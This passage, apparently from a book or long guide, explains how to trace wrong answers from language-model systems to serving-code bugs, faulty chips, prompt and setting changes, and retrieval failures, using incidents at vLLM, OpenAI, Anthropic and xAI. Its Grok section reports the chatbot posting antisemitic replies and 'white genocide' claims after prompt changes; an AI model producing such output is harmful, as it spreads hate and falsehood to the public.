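Programmers make serving programs fast by merging operations, rearranging sums and storing intermediate results for reuse, and each of these tricks can introduce errors. For models with public weights, developers often compare the serving program's output with that of Hugging Face's Transformers library, which does the same mathematics more simply.

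Gu and colleagues describe a fault in vLLM that cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model by nearly 30% on a standard test without producing any warning. One question asked for the total cost of a sandwich order. On the reference implementation, the model calculated $15 for the sandwiches, $3 for crisps and $2 for biscuits, added them to get $20, and reached the correct total of $29 after the delivery fee and tip. On vLLM, it calculated the same three amounts, but then added 15 + 15 + 15 and gave a total of $100. A reader would blame the model's arithmetic for this answer. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they traced the fault to the misuse of sliding-window attention, a technique that limits how much of the earlier text a layer uses.

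Once the two versions disagree, the engineer has to find the first component where they part. This is harder than it sounds, because rounding makes nearly every intermediate number differ slightly. Gu and colleagues therefore measure each difference against the rounding error that one would expect anyway:

R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε)

X_T is the output of one component in the program under test, X_R is the reference's output at the same low precision, and Y_R is the reference's output at full precision. The double bars give the overall size of the difference between two lists of numbers, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the full-precision result is 2.000 and the low-precision reference gives 2.010. If the program under test gives 2.012, R is 1.2, and rounding is enough to explain the error. If it gives 2.300, R is 30. The component to inspect is the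 earliest one at which R rises and stays high.

Their system uses language models to match up the parts of the two programs. On a set of real bugs, it identified the right cause on its first attempt 80% of the time. It also found four new bugs, which the programs' developers confirmed.

The reference may also have bugs. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites an analysis of bugs in Transformers and vLLM which found that most had escaped the existing tests, and that about 40% came from misusing an interface between pieces of software. Both versions may also load the same damaged file of weights and give the same wrong answer. So a disagreement between the two versions is stronger evidence of a fault than agreement is that there isn't one. If the library rents a model whose weights are secret, its engineer can't run a reference. The best substitute is to send the same input to the same model through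 a different cloud provider.

### Nonsense from ChatGPT in February 2024

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began answering ordinary questions with meaningless strings of words. According to the notices in OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), the company identified the problem within seven minutes of announcing an investigation and declared the service normal about seven and a half hours after the announcement.

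The cause was an update meant to improve the user experience, which introduced a fault in the step that chooses token numbers. Neighbouring entries in the fixed list of tokens can have nothing in common, so a slightly wrong number can select an unrelated word. OpenAI adds that its inference kernels, the small routines that perform numerical operations on the chip, gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations.

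This is a very clear example of a code fault, because the wrong results depended on the machine's configuration. But OpenAI didn't name the routines or configurations, or say how many people were affected. Outsiders also can't tell from its explanation whether the scores were wrong or only the selection that followed.

### Three bugs in Claude in August and September 2025

The next case was much harder to diagnose because most answers remained normal. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in time and affected different versions of Claude.

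The first began on 5 August, when the routing code started sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It misrouted 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load among its servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. Around 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Even at a 0.8% rate, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted if the risks were independent. They weren't, because the router tended to keep sending a user to the same server, so a few people got many bad answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic corrected the routing code on 4 September and had installed the correction on all platforms by 18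 September.

A second fault began on 25 August with a wrong configuration on servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. The error sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. A few users who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and others received code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

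The third fault was in a compiler, the software that translates programmers' code into instructions for a chip. The fault dated back to the previous year.

Before Claude's serving code randomly picks a token, it narrows the choice to the most probable ones, keeping just enough for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.99. To do this, it must find the highest-ranked tokens, but a full sort is slow because the model is spread over many chips. Anthropic therefore used a faster method called approximate top-k, which is supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, where they do little harm.

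In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was 0, and they added a workaround for that case. By August 2025 they believed they had found the cause. The model computed its probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the chip's vector processor works natively with 32 bits, so the compiler ran some operations in 32 bits to save time. As a result, two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token were working with differently rounded numbers.

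An invented example shows how a token could be lost this way. Suppose the token "8" has a probability of 0.4400, which the 16-bit format can only store as about 0.4395. One operation, working in 32 bits, finds that the highest probability is 0.4400. A second operation then keeps only the tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least that high. The 16-bit probability of "8" is about 0.4395, so the second operation removes it, even though it is the most probable token.

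The apparent compiler bug was expected behaviour. A compiler setting called `xla_allow_excess_precision`, which is on by default, permits the extra digits. On 26 August, Anthropic released a rewritten version of its sampling code that dealt with the mismatch. The engineers removed the December workaround at the same time because it no longer seemed necessary.

Approximate top-k did contain a separate, deeper bug. At certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. The workaround had hidden this bug by accident for about eight months, which makes it a masked fault of the kind described earlier. Once the workaround was gone, answers from the small model Haiku 3.5 got worse.

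The same prompt could now succeed on one request and fail on the next. The bug also depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before or after the routine and whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on. A small test program gave them firmer evidence, because its results were wrong on TPUs but right on ordinary processors. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, and for the older Opus 3 on 12 September after users reported problems consistent with the bug. Engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as well. They then switched to an exact top-k, which now slowed the model much less than it once would have, and did more of the arithmetic in 32 bits.

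The compiler bug and the misrouting are code faults. The precision mismatch is a less obvious one, because the compiler worked as intended. But Anthropic's sampling code should never lose the most probable token, and it did, so the fault was in that code. The second bug, a wrong configuration, might be a design error, if the software correctly applied a bad setting, or it might have triggered a fault in an optimisation. Anthropic's description fits both.

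### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic tested its models before and during these weeks, and the tests did not register what users were complaining about. A short calculation shows why this could happen even with a sensible test. Suppose a model gets 90% of 1,000 questions right. The standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in such a score, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or about 0.95 points

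A fault that touches 0.8% of requests would affect about 8 of the 1,000 questions. If it made all 8 answers wrong, accuracy would fall by 0.8% × 90% = 0.72 points, because one in ten of those answers would have been wrong anyway. Even this largest possible drop is smaller than the ordinary variation of a single score. The standard error of the difference between two separate runs is larger still, about 1.34 points. The developer would need about 28,000 questions in each run to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% threshold.

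The real effect was probably smaller. Anthropic says that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so many affected requests may still have received an acceptable answer. If the fault spoiled only one in ten affected answers (an invented figure), the score on a test run during the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, would have dropped by just 1.4 points. A test that bypasses the public router and sends its questions straight to a server can't detect misrouting, however many questions it has.

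A paired test is more sensitive. The developer puts the same 1,000 questions to the old and new versions, with both in a repeatable mode, so that only the fault can change an answer. On average, about 7 right answers will become wrong and no wrong answers will become right. McNemar's test then gives (7 − 0)² / 7 = 7, well above the threshold of 3.84. The repeatable mode is essential. If ordinary variation also turned 30 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right, the totals would be 37 and 30, and the statistic would fall to 0.73.

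A test aimed at the fault itself is better still. A program can scan answers to English questions for Thai characters, which a sound system should almost never produce there, and Anthropic has added a check of this kind. If an error is recognisable on sight and affects 0.8% of requests, checking about 370 requests gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Engineers can use the logs to find requests that went to the wrong type of server, without reading any answers. For the top-k bug, code can compare the shortcut's first choice with that of a full sort. All these checks work only for failures that somebody has thought of beforehand.

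InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code in isolation against a known result. The criticism seems fair for the sampling code, since "never drop the most probable token" is easy to state and test. But this bug depended on the batch size and the surrounding operations, so a simple unit test might well have passed.

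Anthropic says its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and that the three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to any one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine. The company has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve the public.

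### How often inference engines go wrong

Companies rarely publish such reports, but the developers of open serving programs discuss their bugs in public. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, classified 929 bugs from five programs. Crashes were the commonest symptom by far, with 603 cases. Another 122 bugs gave unexpected output, and in 102 of these the text itself was wrong:

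| What was wrong with the text | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Garbled characters | 37 |
| Incoherent or meaningless text | 20 |
| Different output in another set-up, with randomness off | 17 |
| Far too short, or never ending | 15 |
| Repetition | 13 |

The most common cause of bugs of all kinds was an incorrectly implemented algorithm, with 184 cases. Faults in splitting text into tokens were rare, with 12 cases. One made a program split words such as "china" incorrectly.

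*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of problems that users reported with open models, has similar findings. Nearly a third of the failures were meaningless text, repetition, ignored instructions or one of a few rarer complaints about quality.

No row in the table stands for a fluent, sensible answer that happens to be false. Such faults exist, as the sandwich order shows, but people report what they recognise as a bug. A reader who sees "5 p.m." will assume that the model got it wrong. The counts are therefore good evidence of how engines fail visibly and poor evidence of how often they cause plausible errors. Gu and colleagues searched for quality problems specifically, and there the commonest symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked fine but scored worse on standard tests. The causes were spread over the whole program:

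- the serving framework, such as the code that schedules requests (30.6%)
- the program's version of the particular model (25.5%)
- numerical kernels (24.5%)
- rounding alone, with no mistake in the logic (19.4%)

### Chips that compute wrongly

Correct software can still give wrong results if the chip running it is faulty. Silent data corruption is a hardware error that changes a result without causing a crash or a warning. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports on the computers in Google's data centres. It estimates that about 5,000 chips in every million have a defect that the manufacturer's tests missed, at least ten times the industry's target, and that about 1,000 in every million corrupt data silently.

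Among machine-learning chips already known to be defective, the median chip gave an incorrect output about once in 1,100 hours of checking, or every 45 days. For the Eastgate question, if an answer occupies eight chips for ten seconds and one chip in a thousand is defective in this way, the chance of an incorrect output during that time is roughly one in 50 million. Hardware is therefore a very unlikely explanation for a single wrong answer picked at random. But this estimate uses the median, and the worst chips fail far more often. If the wrong answers all come from one machine, a hardware fault becomes much more likely.

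Most of the recent evidence comes from training, where thousands of chips work on one job for months, so even rare faults occur regularly. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Meta of a hardware failure every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs. Silent corruption caused roughly 1.4% of these failures, or about one every eight days, which is close to the rate of one every week or two at Google. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs detected in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

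Both ByteDance papers describe how hard it is to catch a bad chip. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU they knew was faulty, and only one run went wrong. At that rate, it takes about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. The errors also appeared only for numbers within certain ranges, so a standard stress test may never trigger them. Zheng and colleagues found that such tests missed more than 60% of their defective GPUs. Their method replays the exact job and data that first raised suspicion, on both the suspect chips and healthy ones, in a mode where the results should match bit for bit. Engineers still tend to suspect the hardware last, after days or weeks of searching for a bug in the code.

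The two companies disagree about what causes the defects. Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing flaws, including some that show up only after a period of use, and don't expect the ageing of old chips to be a cause. Zheng and colleagues caught a quarter of their cases in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared after about a year, which they attribute to gradual wear. Under both explanations, defects can appear after deployment, so a machine that passed its tests last year may need testing again.

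Corruption during training can also change the finished model. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), small deviations may build up over a very large number of updates, though researchers know little about their combined effect. If a faulty chip altered the weights in this way, the error would become part of what the model had learned, and the model would give the same wrong answers even on perfect hardware.

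### Symptoms that suggest a code fault

Certain symptoms make a code fault more likely, but each of them has other possible causes.

| Symptom | Possible code fault | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Quality drops soon after a release | A bug in the new code | A new instruction, setting or set of weights in the same release |
| Wrong answers come from one machine or platform | A defective chip, or a compiler bug | Different settings or older weights there |
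| Garbled text, a foreign script, endless repetition | Corrupted probabilities or token numbers | A temperature set too high, or a weakness in the weights |
| The answer varies at temperature 0 | A routine that fails at some batch sizes | Ordinary rounding |
| The error stops when an optimisation is off | A bug in that optimisation | Different rounding, which tips a near-tie the other way |

People often misread the case in the first row. Anthropic's report of April 2026, for instance, concerns a decline that people could easily have blamed on the machines. Even careful engineers misread the case in the last row, since almost any change to the arithmetic will alter some answers. It helps to test several hundred questions instead of only the one that failed, because a real bug should make the answers worse on balance, while rounding should correct about as many answers as it spoils.

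The evidence is more convincing if the engineer removes the suspected code and the rate of wrong answers falls, then puts the code back and the rate rises again, with the input, weights and machine unchanged. If "5 p.m." turns up just as often on the reference implementation and on a second kind of chip, more work on the serving code is unlikely to help, and the engineer should next check the text that the model received.

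## Checking the instructions, settings and conversation history

A language model keeps no memory of a conversation between requests. Each time a user sends a message, ordinary code rebuilds the whole input from stored pieces and sends it to the model with a few settings. If one of those pieces is wrong, the answer can be wrong even when the machine computes every number correctly.

### What the model receives besides the question

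In a large product, code may build the system prompt from several files and add details such as today's date, so no single file holds the final text. The conversation so far follows the system prompt. If a reader's second message is "And on Friday?", the right answer depends on an earlier mention of Eastgate. For many current models, the history also includes the working the model wrote before its earlier answers. Code often shortens a long history and may remove something the model needs for a later answer.

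The settings are separate from the text. One of them, reasoning effort, controls roughly how much working the model writes before it answers. More effort generally gives better answers, but they take longer and cost more.

Many systems also use a prompt cache, which stores the network's intermediate results for the beginning of an input so that the server doesn't have to recompute them when the next input begins the same way. Apart from rounding differences, a correct cache doesn't change the answer. However, the code that manages the cache may also edit the conversation history to save money, and those edits can change the answer.

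### Recording the input and replaying it

To test this layer, the engineer goes back to the record saved before the first check. That record must contain the text after code has filled in every template, so a screenshot of the question and answer is not enough.

The engineer sends this record to the model again, perhaps 100 times. If "5 p.m." comes up about as often as it does on the live system, the record is probably complete. If it never comes up, either something is missing from the record or the original answer was one the model rarely gives.

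The next step is to change one thing and replay the input alongside a fresh set of unchanged replays. Without this control, random variation from sampling could be mistaken for an effect of the change. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, which compares each changed action with a "placebo" run that repeats the original action. For systems that take several steps before they answer, such as searching, reading and searching again, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples one step and measures how far the distribution of final outcomes shifts.

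The conversation history can be tested in the same way. Suppose the assistant had already told the reader "5 p.m." in an answer about the summer. The engineer deletes that exchange and replays the rest. If the assistant then answers "8 p.m.", the old answer was at least part of the cause. Finding a suspicious passage in the log doesn't establish the cause without such a test, a requirement that *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) states in its title.

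Asking the model which instruction misled it can't replace testing. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested how well models predict the effect of a change to their own input. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a maths problem correctly, with the answer 623. After the researchers inserted a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in 9 of 10 trials and Gemini in all 10. When asked separately whether the insertion would change their answer, both models answered no. Across the whole benchmark, current models did somewhat better than a simple guessing rule, so a model's explanation may suggest what to test first.

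### Removing one instruction at a time

If replaying reproduces the error, the engineer can find the responsible instruction by ablation, removing one line of the system prompt at a time. This works well when a single line causes the error but can fail when two lines have the same effect, much as it did with Watson's overlapping scorers.

In an invented example, the system prompt contains the lines "Answer in under ten words" and "Be brief". The Eastgate page lists two Friday closing times, 5 p.m. for the children's room and 8 p.m. for the branch. A full answer would give both, but a very short one tends to give whichever comes first on the page.

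| Input | Answers of "5 p.m." in 100 replays |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62 |
| Without "Answer in under ten words" | 60 |
| Without "Be brief" | 64 |
| Without both | 9 |

When each line is tested separately, neither instruction seems to matter. Testing every pair would reveal the problem, but a prompt of 20 lines has 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. The Watson team's workarounds, removing related parts together or adding them back to a bare version, usually require fewer tests. *Causal Agent Replay* takes a more systematic approach to the steps of a run, using the Shapley value, which averages the effect of one step over many combinations of the others.

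Ablation also shows that lines that seem unrelated to accuracy can affect it. *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) removed segments from prompts that an automatic method had tuned for five datasets. Scores fell by an average of 0.035 without the response format instructions, and by 0.029 without the sentence giving the model a role. Some loss was to be expected, since the method had tuned these prompts for the same tasks.

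### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three separate changes, none of which involved the model's weights. The API, which other companies' software uses to access the models directly, was unaffected.

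In the first change, on 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6, one of the Claude models, sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, so the company knew quality would fall but misjudged the tradeoff. It made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the default, and on 7 April it reversed the decision. The software applied the setting as intended, so this was a design error. Replaying a few hundred saved tasks at both effort levels would measure the loss of quality directly.

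The second change, released on 26 March, contained a code fault. After an hour without activity, a session's cached results were already gone, so the next message would require reprocessing the history. Anthropic wanted to reduce that processing by clearing older reasoning from the history once, when the user returned. Instead, the code cleared it on every later turn of the session and kept only the most recent block of reasoning. If a user paused after the fifth message, then by the tenth the model should have received at least the reasoning from turns six to nine, but it received only that from turn nine. Its earlier actions remained in the history without the reasons for them, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

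The same bug probably made people reach their usage limits sooner than expected. A prompt cache helps only if the beginning of the input stays the same, and here it kept changing. Engineers looking for this kind of fault can therefore check the cache records as well as the answers.

The bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and tests of the whole product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments, one of which hid it in most sessions, made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. It later had two of its own models review the faulty code. Opus 4.6 did not find the bug, but Opus 4.7 did when it had all the relevant code.

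The third change, also a design error, was an instruction added to the system prompt and released on 16 April with Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. It limited the text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

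The 3% figure needs some caution because Anthropic doesn't give the size of the evaluation or say whether the drop is in percentage points. The drop could also be due to chance if the engineers made many comparisons. If they tried 20 lines on 10 evaluations, they would expect about 10 of the 200 results to cross the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. Chance is a less likely explanation because the drop appeared in both models, and removing one sentence had little downside even if the evidence was weak. The company also says that the instruction caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so 3% may not be the effect of this line alone.

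The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a vague general decline. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first. InfoQ also cites a user who found brevity instructions still in place after the length limit was withdrawn, and who wrote a workaround that improved the results. The workaround countered five suspected problems at once, so it can't show that the length limit was responsible, although InfoQ treats it as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis.

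### What carries over to answering questions

Claude Code mainly writes and edits software, so the 3% can't be applied to a library's assistant. The same faults can occur in question-answering systems, though, because they also have effort settings, shorten conversation histories and often include instructions to be brief.

In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) directly compared neutral system prompts with ones such as "Answer the question briefly", using questions based partly on satire and misinformation. The prompts asking for brevity made 11 of 17 models significantly worse at resisting false content, by up to 20%. The researchers suggest that a short answer leaves too little room to explain why a claim is false.

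But *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that models make more factual errors as an answer grows, mainly because they run out of facts and add speculative details. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports that asking large models for brief answers raised their accuracy by 26 points. That result covers only 115 of 1,485 problems, chosen because small models had done better on them than large ones, so the large models had more room than usual to improve. On the reading-comprehension problems in this group, brevity made the large models fall slightly further behind the small ones.

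The scoring method can change which instruction appears to produce more faithful answers. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tested three instructions on 50 questions and measured how faithful the answers were to the supplied text. Concise answers scored 0.823 and detailed ones 0.644. A statistical correction for length reversed the order, giving concise answers 0.714 and detailed ones 0.824. A developer who wants short answers has to test the instruction on the system's own questions, including some with false premises.

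### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions in public on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, in reply to unrelated questions, it began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, for which there is little evidence. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

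xAI's statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, blames an unauthorised change to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process. xAI restored the earlier prompt, promised to publish its prompts, and set up a monitoring team that works around the clock. It never published the offending text, so outsiders can't replay it. Grok offered its own version of the instruction, which is weak evidence for the reasons that Zeng and colleagues' experiment illustrates. As far as anyone can tell, the software carried out the instruction as written, so this counts as a design error even though the company had not approved the design.

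The July incident began with a code fault. According to the statement from xAI (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July unintentionally added a set of old instructions to Grok's input. Over the next 16 hours, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports. xAI ran ablations and named three lines as the main culprits:

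- one that told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
- one that told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post
- one that told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging

The last two instructions would probably be harmless in a friendly thread, but in a thread that already contained hate speech, the instruction to reflect the tone led Grok to continue the hate speech. xAI disabled Grok on X at about 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, deleted the old instructions, and replayed the threads that had triggered the worst replies to check that the problem was gone.

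xAI published no figures from its ablations, and its account leaves out another change. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the preceding holiday weekend the company had publicly added an instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) adds that xAI removed it on 8 July, the day of the shutdown. With both texts gone on the same day, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

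### Why these errors are easy to reverse and hard to predict

Changing an instruction does not change the model's weights. If a developer restores the old prompt and settings, the model receives the same input as before and should give each answer as often as it did then. Anthropic and xAI could both do this without retraining.

The effect of a new instruction is much harder to predict, because it acts only through the weights and can change answers to questions the writer never considered. The New York Times gave Grok 41 political questions under the prompts xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The prompt changes were meant to make Grok less "woke", and by 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right. But about a third had moved to the left, as the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok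 chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) shows.

Reversing a prompt change has limits too, because a conversation that began under the bad prompt still contains its bad answers, and the error may continue until the user starts a new one. Something else may also have changed in the meantime. In February 2025 an xAI employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and Fortune (2025) reports that the company removed the line after users pointed it out. But *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Grok's answers on the subject stayed softer afterwards. The Decoder suspects that xAI had also altered the model or its output in some other way.

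Instructions also have limited power to correct what a model has learned. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes a post in which Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to correct Grok through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model. OpenAI similarly used an instruction against mentioning goblins to try to suppress a habit that came from training. Such a habit can return when someone uses the same weights without the instruction.

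## Checking the documents the system retrieved

Once the machine and the instructions pass their tests, the engineer checks the text that the code retrieved and added to the question. In this arrangement, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system can lose the information needed for the answer at several points before the model starts writing.

Before anyone asks a question, code cuts each document into passages and stores each passage in an index with its embedding, the list of numbers used to compare it with questions. When a question arrives, some systems first use a model to reword it, so that "And on Friday?" becomes a complete question. Code then ranks the passages by comparing their embeddings with the question's. Many systems add a reranker, a slower and more accurate model that reorders the best candidates. After the ranking, code also trims the top passages to a length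 limit.

### Six questions about a late laptop

Suppose a reader asks the library's assistant, "What do I pay if I bring a laptop back late?" The right answer is $10 a day, but the assistant replies "25 cents a day" and links to the library's page of charges. The engineer asks six questions in order. When a stage fails, the engineer supplies by hand what it should have delivered and continues, because one wrong answer can have several causes.

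1. Was the answer in the collection? The engineer searches the stored copies, not the live website, for the word "laptop". A passage on equipment loans gives the $10 charge, so the answer was there.
2. Did the search find the right passage? The system normally keeps 5 passages. The engineer asks for the top 100 and finds the equipment passage in ninth place, behind several about late books. This resembles Watson's recall failures, in which the right answer never became a candidate. The engineer raises the number of passages to 10.
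3. Did the passage reach the model? The saved input contains seven whole passages and half of an eighth. Each is about 400 tokens long, and code cuts the documents off at 3,000. The ninth passage is still missing, so the first repair would have changed nothing by itself. The engineer raises the limit too.
4. Did the documents contain enough to answer? A colleague who doesn't know the charge reads only the retrieved text and answers "$10 a day". If code had cut the passage out of the middle of a table, leaving the figure but not the word "laptops", the colleague would have been stuck.
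5. Did the model use them? The engineer asks the question 100 times with no documents, 100 times with the right passage alone, and 100 times with all ten passages.
6. Does the citation support the claim? The linked page gives 25 cents a day for books and doesn't mention laptops. The page is real and the figure is on it, so a quick look would probably reassure the reader, but it doesn't support the answer.

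The fifth test might give these (invented) results:

| Documents supplied | "$10" | "25 cents" | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 | 78 |
| The right passage alone | 98 | 0 | 2 |
| All ten passages | 81 | 17 | 2 |

The model can read the equipment passage, but passages about books sometimes cause it to answer wrongly. Position may also contribute, since models tend to neglect text in the middle of a long input. Sending ten passages is therefore a fairly crude fix. A reranker that moved the equipment passage from ninth place to first would let the engineer go back to sending five or fewer.

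### What embedding search can't find

A passage can rank too low because of a bug or a badly chosen setting, but embeddings also have a mathematical limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, treat each question and document as an arrow of length 1 in a space of d dimensions, where d is the number of numbers in the embedding. The closer two arrows point to the same direction, the higher their score. Suppose the right result for a question is a particular set of k documents, and that each of these must outscore every other document by at least 2γ, a safety margin. If some question is to retrieve each possible set of k documents out of n, then

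C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and therefore d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n.

In the proof, two questions that need different sets must rank at least one pair of documents in opposite orders. Given the margin, the tips of their arrows must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ drawn around every tip do not overlap. All these balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, and comparing the volumes gives the largest possible number of questions.

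With γ = 0.1, which the researchers consider roughly standard, a million documents need at least 12 dimensions for every pair to be retrievable, 52 for every set of 10, and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models use about 4,096. For a question that one passage answers, such as the laptop question, the formula requires only 6, so the theorem does not explain why a system would miss that passage. It matters more for questions that combine conditions, such as "Which branches lend laptops, open on Sunday and have a lift?"

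Real models do much worse than the bound. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short profiles of people and the things they like. Its 1,000 questions take the form "Who likes apples?", and exactly two profiles are right for each. The embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right profiles into their top 100 results. In a version with only 46 profiles, none solved the task even when allowed 20 results. Training one model on similar examples hardly helped.

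However, the small version of the test is evidence against a purely mathematical explanation. When Weller and colleagues let a computer adjust the arrows freely to fit the test, 12 dimensions were enough for its 46 documents, and the models they tested had at least 1,024. They acknowledge that other weaknesses must be involved, and they can't predict which combinations a given model will miss.

BM25, a much older method that scores documents by the words they share with the question, came close to a perfect score on LIMIT. But when the researchers replaced the items in the profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", its score on the small version fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for one of the embedding models. An engineer can therefore run both searches on a question the system got wrong. If only the keyword search finds the passage, the embeddings are at fault,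 while a passage found only by the embedding search probably uses different words from the question.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions at once, got everything right. This is good evidence for using a reranker, but a reranker can only reorder what the first search found.

### When the documents are enough and the answer is still wrong

The fourth and fifth questions are easy to confuse, because a retrieved page can be on the right subject and still not answer the user's question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study done largely at Google, gives a definition that separates them. Documents are sufficient if and only if some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in them. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas.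 Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

An outdated page that gives the wrong closing time is still sufficient under this definition, because the answer doesn't have to be true. The test therefore works on live questions that have no answer key, but a pass on the fourth question doesn't show that the page is right.

The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply the definition at scale. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. A simpler method, checking whether the known right answer appeared anywhere in the text, matched on 81%, which is decent for one line of code.

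They then tested several 2024 models on about 450 to 500 questions from each of three question sets. Even with sufficient documents, the models answered a substantial share of questions incorrectly, and they usually gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Better retrieval can't fix those errors. With insufficient documents, the stronger models still answered 35–62% of questions correctly, so a correct answer is weak evidence that retrieval worked. Some of these correct answers came from training, and others came from guessing on yes-or-no questions or filling in a missing step.

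Adding documents also made the models less willing to abstain:

| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this decline is desirable, since a model that has the right page should answer. But the models also answered when the documents didn't help, and were then often wrong. Making a system abstain whenever the documents are insufficient would remove these errors, but also many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the judge's verdict with the model's stated confidence. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10%. A library might still prefer the stricter rule, because a reader can't check an answer that none of the library's pages supports.

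### How often each stage is to blame

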